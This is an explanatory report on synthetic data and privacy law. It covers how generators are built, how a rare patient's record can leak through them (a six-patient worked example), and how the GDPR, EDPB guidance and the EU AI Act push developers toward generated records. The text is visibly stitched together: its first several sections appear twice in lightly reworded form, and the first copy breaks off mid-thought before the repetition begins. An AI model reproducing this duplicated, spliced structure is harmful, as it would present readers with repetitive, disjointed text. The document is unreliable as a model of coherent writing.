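# Synthetic data and privacy law: why the GDPR and HIPAA push AI developers toward generated records, and what those records can still reveal

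## What synthetic data is and how it is made

Synthetic data is artificial data that a computer program generates to stand in for records of real people or events. A hospital with records of 50,000 patients can train a program on them and use it to generate 50,000 new records that have about the same mix of ages, diagnoses and drugs but don't belong to actual patients. AI developers use synthetic data partly because privacy laws limit what they may do with the original records. The main such laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Europe and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in American health care. Vendors often say that these laws don't cover the artificial records.

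The idea predates the current interest in AI. It came from official statistics, where survey offices want to publish detailed answers without exposing the people who gave them. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed treating everyone a survey had not sampled as missing data. A statistical model would fill in their answers, and the office would publish these synthetic records in place of the real respondents' records. Roderick Little suggested in the same year that an office could replace only the sensitive or identifying values. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) dates the first practical use to 1997, when the US Federal Reserve replaced risky monetary amounts in its Survey of Consumer Finances with synthetic values. Ten years later the Census Bureau released an income survey linked to Social Security and tax records, in which almost all of more than 600 variables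 were synthetic. Computer scientists came to the subject separately, mostly because they wanted data for training machine learning models.

### Four things that share the name

Some synthetic data is made without any individual's records. The usual example in health care is Synthea, an open-source program from MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview* explains that the program starts from census figures for a region, invents residents to match, and simulates each one's life from birth to death or the present day using a set of disease modules. Each module works like a flow chart in which a patient might, for example, wait some years, develop appendicitis with a certain probability, go to hospital and have an operation. Programmers write the modules from published disease statistics and care guidelines.

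This kind of simulation gives up a good deal of realism. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) examined 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, and found that their ages and sexes closely matched those of the state's real population. But no simulated patient had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients. Only 0.7% of simulated patients died within 30 days of a hospital admission for a flare-up of chronic lung disease, compared with 7% of real patients, though a looser definition raised the simulated figure to 5.7%. The simulation's modules followed clinical guidelines, which describe care that goes as it should.

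Little proposed partly synthetic tables, in which the publisher keeps the real rows and replaces some of the columns, so each row still belongs to a real person. *Synthetic data*, by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gives the example of a table of emergency admissions with synthetic locations and admission times but the real causes of admission.

In a fully synthetic table, every value comes from a generator, a model or algorithm that learns patterns from real records (the source records) and produces new ones. Most vendors sell this kind of data, and most of the legal argument is about it.

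Finally, people also use the term for text, images and tables generated by large pretrained models. A developer can ask a language model for 500 invented discharge letters without showing it a real one, and *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* describes such prompting as an established way to make biomedical data. But the letters may not look much like those of any particular hospital. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, note that developers often have to train the model further on their own sensitive data before its output is useful. The model is then a generator trained on source records, and its pretraining doesn't change the question of what it may reveal about them.

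In *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) rank these methods by how much detail each takes from real records. They rate the risk of disclosure as nil for placeholder values, low for data simulated from summary statistics, high for data from a model fitted to individual records, and very high if that model is a deep neural network. They would not call simulated data "synthetic", since a privacy officer has to check simulated and synthetic data in different ways. The distinction is useful here because generated data can leak source records only if the generator was given them. In this report, "synthetic data" without further qualification means the output of a generator trained on source records.

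### From six patients to a synthetic table

The whole process has four steps, and a very small example is enough to follow them. Suppose a clinic has six patients.

| Patient | Age | Sex | Diagnosis | In hospital last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 50 | F | asthma | no |
| 2 | under 50 | F | asthma | no |
| 3 | under 50 | M | asthma | yes |
| 4 | 50 or over | M | heart failure | yes |
| 5 | 50 or over | F | heart failure | no |
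| 6 | 50 or over | M | Fabry disease (rare, inherited) | yes |

The first step is assembling these source records. The second is training. The simplest generator calculates proportions for each column separately: half the patients are under 50, half are women, half have asthma, a third have heart failure, one in six has Fabry disease, and half went to hospital. It stores only those proportions. The third step is sampling. To make a new row, the program draws an age, a sex, a diagnosis and a hospital history independently of one another, and it can repeat this for any number of rows.

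Over many rows, each column's distribution comes out right, but the relationships between columns do not. Every patient under 50 in the clinic has asthma, but only half of the synthetic patients under 50 do. About one synthetic row in six shows a person under 50 with heart failure, though the clinic has never had such a patient. Turner and colleagues use this as their trivial example of a mismatch between generator and analysis, because someone who models each column separately cannot expect to find valid correlations in the result.

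A somewhat better generator is the textbook method known as naive Bayes, which Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe among the early approaches. It picks one column as the target, say diagnosis, and counts each of the other columns within each diagnosis. To make a row it draws a diagnosis first, then an age, a sex and a hospital history from the counts for that diagnosis. Now the young patients all have asthma again. But in the clinic's records every man had been in hospital and no woman had, and the generator never counted sex and hospital stays together, so that pattern mostly disappears. In the long run the two generators compare like this:

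| | Source records | Columns counted separately | Counted by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-50s who have asthma | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Rows fitting "men went to hospital, women did not" | 100% | 50% | 61% |
| Fabry rows that match patient 6 on every column | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |

Patient 6 is an outlier, a person whose record is unusual in the dataset. He is the clinic's only Fabry patient, so the counts for that diagnosis describe only him, and every synthetic Fabry patient is a man of 50 or over who has been in hospital. This matches his record exactly, although nobody told the program to copy it. If the clinic samples six rows, the chance that at least one of them matches his record is about two in three.

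Making the generator more faithful does not help him, because one that counted all four columns together would preserve every pattern in the table by reproducing the six source rows. A table of six is an extreme case. In a large dataset, many patients share most combinations of values, so no one person shapes the counts, although people with rare conditions stay exposed even in larger datasets. Cormode and colleagues describe the field as an attempt to balance two dangers: synthetic data very close to the original may leak it, but data far from the original is no substitute for it. They add that when a rare disease has only a handful of cases, changing the details may hide the pattern researchers need, and a secure environment for working on the real data may suit better. When a generator stores particular source records, researchers call it memorisation. The main formal defence, differential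 privacy, usually works by adding calibrated random noise during training.

The fourth step is release. The clinic can publish one synthetic table and delete the generator, or it can let others use the generator. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that commercial products mostly took the first approach between 2018 and 2022. Newer products let customers draw any number of datasets from the generator and request records of a particular kind to rebalance a table. With one release of six rows, patient 6 has a one in three chance of not appearing. A user who can draw 10,000 rows, or simply request Fabry patients, will certainly see his record. Someone who obtains the generator's stored parameters can read the counts directly, without sampling. Cormode and colleagues accordingly distinguish between attackers who have only the published data, those who can sample at will, and those who hold the model's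 parameters.

### The main families of generator

Statistical generators refine the counting in the example and are fairly easy to inspect. Copulas reproduce the shape of each column and the correlations between pairs of columns. Decision trees predict one column from the others and draw values from the resulting groups. Graphical models identify which columns depend on each other and store joint proportions only for those combinations.

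A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One generates records, the other classifies records as real or generated, and the first improves until the second can no longer reliably distinguish them. CTGAN is the version commonly used for tables. Training is unstable, and the generated records sometimes have the wrong proportions even within a single column.

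Diffusion models gradually add random noise to real records and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into new records. Cormode and colleagues report that TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, preserves the statistics of the source data far better than CTGAN.

Language models can produce tables too. The GReaT method writes each row as a sentence, fine-tunes a pretrained model on the sentences, and has it complete new ones. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) observes that rows from diffusion and language models can be plausible enough in meaning to pass checks based only on statistical distributions.

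In neural models, any influence patient 6 had is still present in the network's parameters, but it is harder to detect there than in the table of counts that naive Bayes uses.

### Reasons other than the law

Some developers make synthetic records to get around privacy rules, but the health literature suggests that motives are mixed. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 studies that had generated synthetic patient tables and put them to clinical use. In 22 of them, the main purpose was to enlarge a dataset so that a predictive model would perform better. In 10 it was to share data while protecting privacy, in 3 to simulate trials or control groups, and in 2 to correct bias. The sample is small, and the count probably understates the privacy motive because the reviewers left out studies that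 dealt with privacy alone. Still, the results suggest that the field does not exist only because of the GDPR and HIPAA.

The most common complaint about real data is that there is too little of it. A model that predicts death needs examples of patients who died, but in one breast cancer dataset of 4,024 patients, survivors outnumbered them by about 5.5 to 1. The researchers generated synthetic records of patients who died until the two groups were equal in size. Another team used synthetic records to enlarge its colorectal cancer dataset to five times its original size and improved a standard accuracy score by up to 16.7%.

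I would not lean too hard on such gains.

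## What synthetic data is and how it is made

Synthetic data is data that a computer program produces to stand in for records of real people or events. A hospital with records of 50,000 patients can train a program on them to generate 50,000 new records with about the same mix of ages, diagnoses and drugs, but with no row that corresponds to an actual patient. AI developers use synthetic data partly because privacy laws limit what they may do with real records. The main such laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Europe and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in American health care. Vendors often say that these laws do not cover synthetic records.

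The idea of synthetic data came from official statistics, where survey offices want to publish detailed answers without exposing the people who gave them. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed treating everyone a survey had not sampled as missing data. A statistical model would fill in their answers, and the office would publish these filled-in people in place of the real respondents. Roderick Little suggested in the same year that an office could replace only the sensitive or identifying values. Drechsler and Haensch (2024), in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, date the first practical use to 1997, when the US Federal Reserve replaced risky monetary amounts in its Survey of Consumer Finances with synthetic values. Ten years later the Census Bureau released an income survey linked to Social Security and tax records, in which almost all of more than 600 variables were synthetic. Computer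 scientists took up the subject separately, mostly because they wanted data for training machine learning models.

### Four things that share the name

Some synthetic data is made without any individual's records. The usual example in health care is Synthea, an open-source program from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, the program starts from census figures for a region, invents residents to match, and uses a set of disease modules to simulate each one's life from birth to death or the present day. A module is a kind of flow chart in which, for example, a patient waits some years, develops appendicitis with a certain probability, goes to hospital and has an operation. Programmers write the modules from published disease statistics and care guidelines.

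This kind of simulation loses a good deal of realism. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts and found that their ages and sexes matched the state's real population well. But none of the simulated patients had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients. Of those admitted to hospital for a flare-up of chronic lung disease, 0.7% died within 30 days, compared with 7% of real patients, though a looser definition raised the simulated figure to 5.7%. The modules followed clinical guidelines, which describe care that goes as it should.

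Little proposed partly synthetic tables, in which each row still belongs to a real person but the publisher replaces the values in some columns with synthetic ones. *Synthetic data*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gives the example of a table of emergency admissions with synthetic locations and admission times but the real causes of admission.

In a fully synthetic table, every value comes from a generator, a model or algorithm that learns patterns from real records, called the source records, and produces new records.

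Finally, synthetic data also includes text, images and tables generated by large pretrained models. A developer can ask a language model for 500 invented discharge letters without showing it any real ones, and *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* lists such prompting among the current ways of making biomedical data. However, the letters may not look much like those of any particular hospital. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, note that developers often have to train the model further on their own sensitive data before its output is useful. The model can then leak those records, like any other generator trained on source records.

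Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, rank methods by how much detail they take from real records. They rate the disclosure risk as nil for placeholder values, low for data simulated from summary statistics, high for data from a model fitted to individual records, and very high if that model uses deep learning. They would not call simulated data "synthetic", because a privacy officer has to check the two in quite different ways. Simulated data cannot reveal a patient record that nobody supplied, so leakage is a concern only when source records were used. Without further qualification, "synthetic data" therefore means the output of a generator trained on source records.

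### From six patients to a synthetic table

The process has four steps, and a very small example is enough to follow them. Suppose a clinic has six patients.

| Patient | Age | Sex | Diagnosis | In hospital last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 50 | F | asthma | no |
| 2 | under 50 | F | asthma | no |
| 3 | under 50 | M | asthma | yes |
| 4 | 50 or over | M | heart failure | yes |
| 5 | 50 or over | F | heart failure | no |
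| 6 | 50 or over | M | Fabry disease (rare, inherited) | yes |

Assembling these source records is the first step. The second is training. The simplest generator counts the values in each column separately: half the patients are under 50, half are women, half have asthma, a third have heart failure, one in six has Fabry disease, and half went to hospital. It stores only those proportions. The third step is sampling, in which the program makes a new row by drawing an age, a sex, a diagnosis and a hospital history, each independently of the others. It can make any number of rows this way.

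Over many rows, each column matches the clinic's data, but the links between columns do not. Every patient under 50 in the clinic has asthma, but only half of the synthetic patients under 50 do, and about one synthetic row in six shows a person under 50 with heart failure, a combination absent from the clinic's records. More generally, Turner and colleagues point out that modeling columns one by one cannot be expected to produce valid correlations.

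A somewhat better generator is the textbook method known as naive Bayes, which Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe among the early approaches. It picks one column as the target, say diagnosis, and counts each of the other columns within each diagnosis. To make a row it draws a diagnosis first, then an age, a sex and a hospital history from the counts for that diagnosis. Now the young patients all have asthma again. But in the clinic's records every man had been in hospital and no woman had, and the generator never counted sex and hospital stays together, so that pattern mostly disappears. In the long run the two generators compare like this:

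| | Source records | Columns counted separately | Columns counted by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-50s who have asthma | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Rows fitting "men went to hospital, women did not" | 100% | 50% | 61% |
| Fabry rows that match patient 6 on every column | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |

Patient 6 is an outlier, a person whose record is unusual in the dataset. He is the clinic's only Fabry patient, so the counts for that diagnosis come from his record alone. Although the naive Bayes generator was not told to copy anything, every synthetic Fabry patient it produces is a man of 50 or over who has been in hospital, which matches his record exactly. If the clinic samples six rows, the chance that at least one of them matches his record is about two in three.

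A more faithful generator would not protect him. One that counted all four columns together would preserve every pattern in the table, but only by reproducing the source rows. A table of six is an extreme case. In a large dataset, most combinations of values come from many patients, so no one person affects the counts much, but people with rare conditions remain exposed. Cormode and colleagues describe the field as a tightrope, because synthetic data must be close enough to the original to substitute for it, but data that is very close may reveal the original. They add that when a dataset has only a few cases of a rare disease, changing the details may hide the pattern researchers need, and a secure environment for working on the real data may be better. When a generator stores particular source records, researchers call it memorisation. The main formal defence, differential privacy, usually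 works by adding calibrated random noise during training.

The last step is release, and the clinic's choice here affects how much an attacker can learn. It can publish one synthetic table and delete the generator, which Ganev and De Cristofaro report is largely how commercial products worked between 2018 and 2022. Newer products let customers use the generator itself to draw any number of datasets, or to request records of a particular kind in order to rebalance a table. If the clinic publishes six rows, patient 6 has a one in three chance of not appearing. A user who can draw 10,000 rows, or request Fabry patients, is almost certain to see his record. Someone who obtains the generator's stored parameters can read the counts directly, without sampling. Cormode and colleagues therefore distinguish between attackers who have only the published data, those who can sample at will, and those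 who hold the model's parameters.

### The main families of generator

Statistical generators refine the counting in the example. Copulas reproduce the distribution of values in each column and the correlations between pairs of columns. Decision trees predict one column from the others and draw values from the resulting groups. Graphical models identify which columns depend on each other and store joint proportions only for those combinations.

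A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One generates records, and the other classifies records as real or generated. The first improves until the second can no longer reliably distinguish the two. CTGAN is a widely used GAN for tables. Training can be unstable, and the generated data sometimes has the wrong proportions even within a single column.

Diffusion models gradually add random noise to real records and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into new records. Cormode and colleagues report that TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, preserves the statistics of the source data far better than CTGAN.

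Language models can produce tables too. The GReaT method writes each row as a sentence, fine-tunes a pretrained model on the sentences, and has it complete new ones. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) observes that rows from diffusion and language models can be plausible enough in meaning to pass checks of statistical distributions alone.

Any influence patient 6 has on a neural generator is in the network's parameters, where it is harder to see than in the table of counts that naive Bayes uses.

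### Reasons other than the law

Some developers make synthetic records to get around privacy rules such as the GDPR and HIPAA, but the health literature suggests that these rules are not the only reason. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that had generated synthetic patient tables and put them to a clinical use. The main purpose was to enlarge a dataset so that a predictive model would perform better in 22 studies, to share data while protecting privacy in 10, to simulate trials or control groups in 3, and to correct bias in 2. The review excluded studies that dealt only with privacy, so it probably understates that motive, and 37 studies is a small sample.

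Developers most often use synthetic data to make up for a shortage of real data. A model needs examples of patients who died to learn to predict death, but in one breast cancer dataset of 4,024 patients, survivors outnumbered them by about 5.5 to 1. The researchers generated synthetic records of patients who died until the two groups were equal. Another team used synthetic records to expand its colorectal cancer dataset to five times its original size, which improved a standard accuracy score by up to 16.7%.

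These gains should be discounted somewhat, because 34 of the 37 studies tested their models only on data from the same source. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) also explains that enlarging a dataset should often achieve little, because a generator trained on a small dataset cannot supply information that the dataset lacks. In recent comparisons, adding synthetic data did about as well as repeating the rare records, or modestly better. The same limit applies to balancing groups, since a hospital with very few patients from some minority cannot learn from its own generator what the missing patients are like. Another hospital's data or a pretrained model may help, because they add new information.

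Cost and delay are also reasons to use synthetic data. Turner and colleagues cite a collaboration between Australian and Canadian hospitals that ran the same analysis in two ways. Setting up the synthetic data took one month, while setting up a federated analysis, which runs the computation where the records are held, took a year and a half. The results were consistent. Privacy rules contributed to that delay, so saving time and dealing with privacy law were overlapping motives. Researchers who want to use the European Union's detailed income survey can also practise and write their code on a synthetic version while they wait for permission to use the real one.

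The reason for making synthetic data affects how much leakage matters. A hospital that generates records to enlarge its own training set may never share them outside the hospital. Only 4 of the 37 health studies stated whether the synthetic data was meant to be released, and 15 described no privacy protection beyond basic access controls.

### The argument from synthetic to unrestricted

The legal motive rests on a short piece of reasoning:

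1. Privacy law restricts training AI on personal records.
2. It does not restrict the use of anonymous data, that is, data that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person.
3. Synthetic records are anonymous.
4. So developers may use synthetic records freely.

The argument for exempting synthetic data takes the same form under HIPAA, which exempts health data that meets one of its two standards for de-identification. Vendors rely on versions of this argument. Ganev and De Cristofaro find that providers commonly claim to meet the GDPR's standard of anonymity and that these claims remain largely unverified. Kulynych and colleagues quote the health data company MDClone, which promises data as useful as the original "all the while preserving patient privacy".

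Even if all of this holds, it covers only the finished records. Developers still have to train the generator on real records, and the law's usual restrictions on personal data apply to that training.

The case for synthetic data depends mostly on the claim that its records are anonymous, but records of made-up people can still reveal the real data behind them. *What is Synthetic Data?*, an explainer on differential privacy, gives the example of adding ten years to the age in every real record and calling the result synthetic. No row is now true of the person it came from, yet anyone who knows the rule can subtract ten and recover the whole dataset. Real generators are less crude, but unless they have a formal privacy guarantee, the only way to find out how much of the source data their output reveals is to attack it. A court or regulator must then decide whether that amount is acceptable.

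## What the GDPR restricts, and why that makes synthetic records attractive

As the case for synthetic data assumes, European privacy law restricts training AI on personal records. It does so by setting conditions that some organisations can meet much more easily than others. A hospital, for example, might want to train a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month, using 50,000 files it compiled to treat people. A bank might want to predict who will default on a loan, using account histories it keeps to run its customers' accounts.

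The GDPR applies to both projects because it covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, which the law calls processing. Storing a record, copying it into a training set and training a model on it all count as processing. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

### The conditions for reusing real records

Both organisations need one of the six lawful grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Asking 50,000 former patients for consent takes months, many will not reply, and those who agree can withdraw consent later. A contract doesn't help the bank much, since it can run a current account without a default model. Private developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection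 Board (EDPB), through which Europe's national regulators issue common guidance, sets out the test in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer must pursue a legitimate interest and need personal data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest. Public authorities may not use this ground for their official tasks, so a public hospital has to find a law that gives it the task.

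To justify using real records, the bank must show that it needs them, which would be hard if it could train an equally good model on synthetic ones. Synthetic records are often a worse substitute, though, and the bank can then cite that as a reason to use the real ones.

Health data has stricter rules. Article 9 forbids processing it, along with data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, unless one of ten exemptions applies. The hospital keeps its files under the exemption for providing and managing health care. That exemption might cover a tool for planning its own wards, but is unlikely to cover a product it wants to sell. A product would more likely rely on explicit consent or on the exemption for scientific research, which applies only where EU or national law provides for it. National laws differ, so a project with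 hospitals in three countries may need three legal analyses.

Article 9 affects the bank because account histories show payments to fertility clinics, churches and trade unions. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that if an organisation processes sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, Article 9's prohibition covers all the data. So the bank has to strip out the revealing payments or find an exemption for the whole set.

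Article 5 also requires an organisation to collect data for a specified purpose and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists the factors to weigh: the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship in which people gave the data, how sensitive it is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards there are. The hospital's own readmission model does fairly well, because patients would expect a hospital to try to improve their care. A plan to license the files to an AI company does badly, because patients gave their doctors this information in confidence and for treatment. The GDPR presumes that scientific research, including privately funded research, is compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. How much commercial product development counts as research is disputed.

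Article 5 also requires data minimisation, which means the controller may use only the data it needs. This is hard to reconcile with how people build neural networks. A developer usually wants every column, because nobody knows in advance which ones will predict readmission, and wants to keep the data afterwards for retraining.

Patients and customers can still ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, and in some circumstances have the data erased. If the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task, they can also object, and the controller must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Hospitals can often refuse to erase the medical file itself, because the law requires them to keep it, but that doesn't entitle them to keep a second copy in a training set. Erasure is harder once a model has been trained, because deleting a row from the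 training table doesn't remove its influence on the model's parameters. The dependable way to remove that influence is to retrain without the row. Whether the parameters themselves count as personal data depends on the model, according to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024.

The GDPR also restricts sending records outside the European Economic Area. If the hospital hires a developer outside the area, even one who only views the files remotely, the European Commission must have decided that the developer's country protects data adequately. Otherwise the hospital needs a substitute, such as standard contract clauses together with an assessment of local law. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for breaking these rules by sending European users' data to the United States.

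The most serious breaches, including breaches of the Article 5 principles, people's rights and the transfer rules, carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €400 million. Each member state decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies, so public hospitals in some countries face no fines. Regulators can also order a controller to stop processing, which a developer who has already built a product on the data may fear more than a fine.

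### What anonymity removes

These restrictions do not apply to anonymous data, according to Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles. Recitals do not bind as articles do, but Article 2 limits the regulation to personal data, so the result is the same. The EDPB reaches this conclusion in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it opened for public comment in July, and adds that anonymous data can be used more freely.

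The second premise of the argument for synthetic data is therefore sound as a statement of law, with one complication. The same file can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on who has the means to identify the people in it. The difference between the hospital that makes a synthetic table and a company that receives it is large:

| GDPR duty | Hospital that makes the synthetic table | Company that receives it, if the table is anonymous for that company |
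|---|---|---|
| Lawful ground (Art. 6) | Needed to train the generator | None |
| Exemption for health data (Art. 9) | Needed to train the generator | None |
| Purpose limitation | Training the generator must be compatible with the reason for collecting the files | Any purpose |
| Minimisation | Applies to the columns and files given to the generator | None |
| Access, erasure, objection | Apply to the source records, and to the generator if it holds personal data | None |
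| Transfers abroad | Apply if anyone outside the area handles the source records | Can store and share the table anywhere, as long as it stays anonymous |
| Fines | Possible for any breach above | None for using the table |

The right-hand column appeals to developers because anonymous data comes with fewer legal duties. A start-up that receives the patient files must work out its lawful ground and exemption, answer patients' requests, and negotiate a contract for each server abroad. With an anonymous table, it can train ten models, keep the data for years and share it with a partner in Singapore. It can also combine the table with one from another hospital without checking whether both sets of patients agreed to the same uses, though it must check that the combined table is still anonymous.

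### Making synthetic records is itself processing

The hospital, however, has to train its generator on real files, and this is the main legal objection to the idea that synthetic data avoids the GDPR. According to the EDPB, data protection principles apply to any operation on personal data, including anonymisation. Anonymisation therefore needs a lawful ground under Article 6, and also an exemption under Article 9 if the dataset contains sensitive data.

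The passage is about anonymisation and does not mention synthetic data by name. But the guidelines define anonymisation broadly, as any processing that successfully produces anonymous data, whether or not the controller deletes the original. Training a generator on patient files to release an anonymous table fits that definition. If the table turns out not to be anonymous, the hospital has processed personal data to produce more personal data, which leaves the hospital worse off.

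The EDPB allows controllers to presume that anonymisation has the same lawful ground and exemption as the earlier processing, as long as it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. A hospital that already analyses its files to plan staffing can probably rely on this to make a safer synthetic table for its planners. A hospital that makes a table to sell to an AI company probably can't, because it compiled the files for treatment. It would have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or find another lawful ground, much as it would if it wanted to train the company's model itself.

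Under the legitimate interests test, a hospital might still find it easier to justify running a generator than sharing its records. The test considers how much the processing affects people, and a generator that runs for a weekend on the hospital's own servers affects patients less than files that circulate among developers for years. The EDPB says that anonymising data immediately and deleting the originals at once also counts in the controller's favour. This helps a company that collects data only to anonymise it, but does little for a hospital, which needs the originals to treat its patients.

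Synthetic data may do little to solve the hospital's own legal problem. If the hospital has a legal basis and an exemption broad enough to train a generator on its files, it may well be allowed to train the readmission model on them directly. Using a synthetic table would then add a step, and probably reduce accuracy somewhat, for little legal gain. Without that basis and exemption, the hospital cannot lawfully train the generator either. The legal benefit therefore goes mostly to recipients of the synthetic data, and to later uses by people who never see the original files.

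The hospital also has to tell patients that it will process their data to produce anonymous data, and it should not call the result "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still identify them. It should document how it made and tested the table, and keep those records. Article 35 requires a formal impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, as large-scale use of health data usually is. If the hospital pays a vendor to run the generator, the vendor handles personal data on the hospital's instructions, even if the output is anonymous, so the two need the contract that the GDPR requires.

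Sometimes the table is anonymous for the recipient but not for the hospital, which still holds the originals and perhaps the generator too. In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided a related case, *EDPS v SRB*, about coded comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. It held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. An organisation that plans to share such a file must therefore name the recipients, even if they could never identify anyone. The EDPB also says that anonymous data can become personal again as methods of identification improve, and its holders must then comply with the GDPR.

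### Rules that tell developers to try synthetic data first

Besides the restrictions on real records, developers have another reason to use synthetic data, because some European rules require or advise them to consider it first. The EDPB's web scraping guidelines, which cover companies that copy data from websites to train generative AI, list synthetic data among the ways to comply with minimisation. Before collecting anything, a company should consider using synthetic data instead. After collecting, it should, where feasible, replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data, anonymise it, or pseudonymise it by replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes.

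A company that uses synthetic data from the start avoids collecting personal data only if the records come from somewhere else, such as a simulator or a generator that someone has already trained. A company that scrapes personal data and then replaces it with synthetic data still needs a lawful ground for the original collection. Replacing the data limits how long it is kept and how many people handle it.

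The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, turns the advice into a legal condition in two places. The first affects the bank's default model, because the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data. To find out whether its model turns down members of an ethnic minority more often than other applicants, the bank needs to know who belongs to the minority, and Article 9 of the GDPR forbids it to process that information without an exemption. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if they cannot do so effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it away from other parties, delete it once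 they have corrected the bias, and record why other data would not work.

I don't expect the condition to rule out real data very often, because making a good enough synthetic test set usually requires somebody to have processed the sensitive data already. A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity, for example, has no data for training a generator to produce realistic customer records that include it. The bank could use census statistics, but those would not show how its model treats its minority applicants.

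Article 59 contains the other condition, which applies to regulatory sandboxes. In these, developers build and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, as the hospital wants to do. The system must serve a substantial public interest in health care or another listed field. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must be unable to meet them effectively with "anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data". The developer must also keep the data in an isolated environment, make no decisions about the people in it, and delete it at the end. The phrase "other non-personal data" suggests that the drafters considered synthetic data inherently non-personal, but a list in a condition about sandboxes is a weak basis for deciding whether it is.

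Developers who rely on either provision should check its current wording, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and many guides still quote the 2024 text. The amending package proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). The European Commission's draft of that article kept the condition about synthetic data and extended the exemption to developers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk class, so many more companies would have had to consider synthetic data first. The EU's institutions negotiated a compromise in May, which also changed the rules on sandboxes, as Digital Watch reported in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Parliament approved the measures in June, and they came into force in July.

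### How the motive may weaken

The amendments to the AI Act were half of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The other half, which is still a proposal, would amend the GDPR and could make real records easier to use and synthetic ones less necessary. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the people behind it. It also proposed a new Article 88c, under which developers could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

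The member states, negotiating through the Council, at first resisted both ideas. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had explicitly opposed Article 88c. By June, supporters of reform were complaining. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that the Council had moved most of what survived into future EDPB guidance and into recitals, which are not binding in the way the law's articles are.

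On 21 October 2026, after failing to agree two weeks earlier, the ambassadors of the member states adopted a negotiating position that restored the AI provision as Article 88bis. The position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, links this to a joint opinion by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

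Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the AI article would let developers process personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent, when they develop or operate an AI system. People would keep the right to object, and developers would need safeguards, whichever lawful ground they used. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, but whether they may do so is contested, and the article would settle the question. Cornelißen reads the article as keeping the balancing test, because the test is part of the legal ground the article refers to.

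noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads it very differently. The group, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded to bring privacy cases, calls the change "digital expropriation" and says that it would make the use of personal data for AI lawful almost automatically. On this account a company could train on decades of old messages and posts, including those of people who were never its customers, and its commercial interest would normally win. The group also points out that the safeguards in the article refer to duties that apply under the GDPR anyway, so they add nothing.

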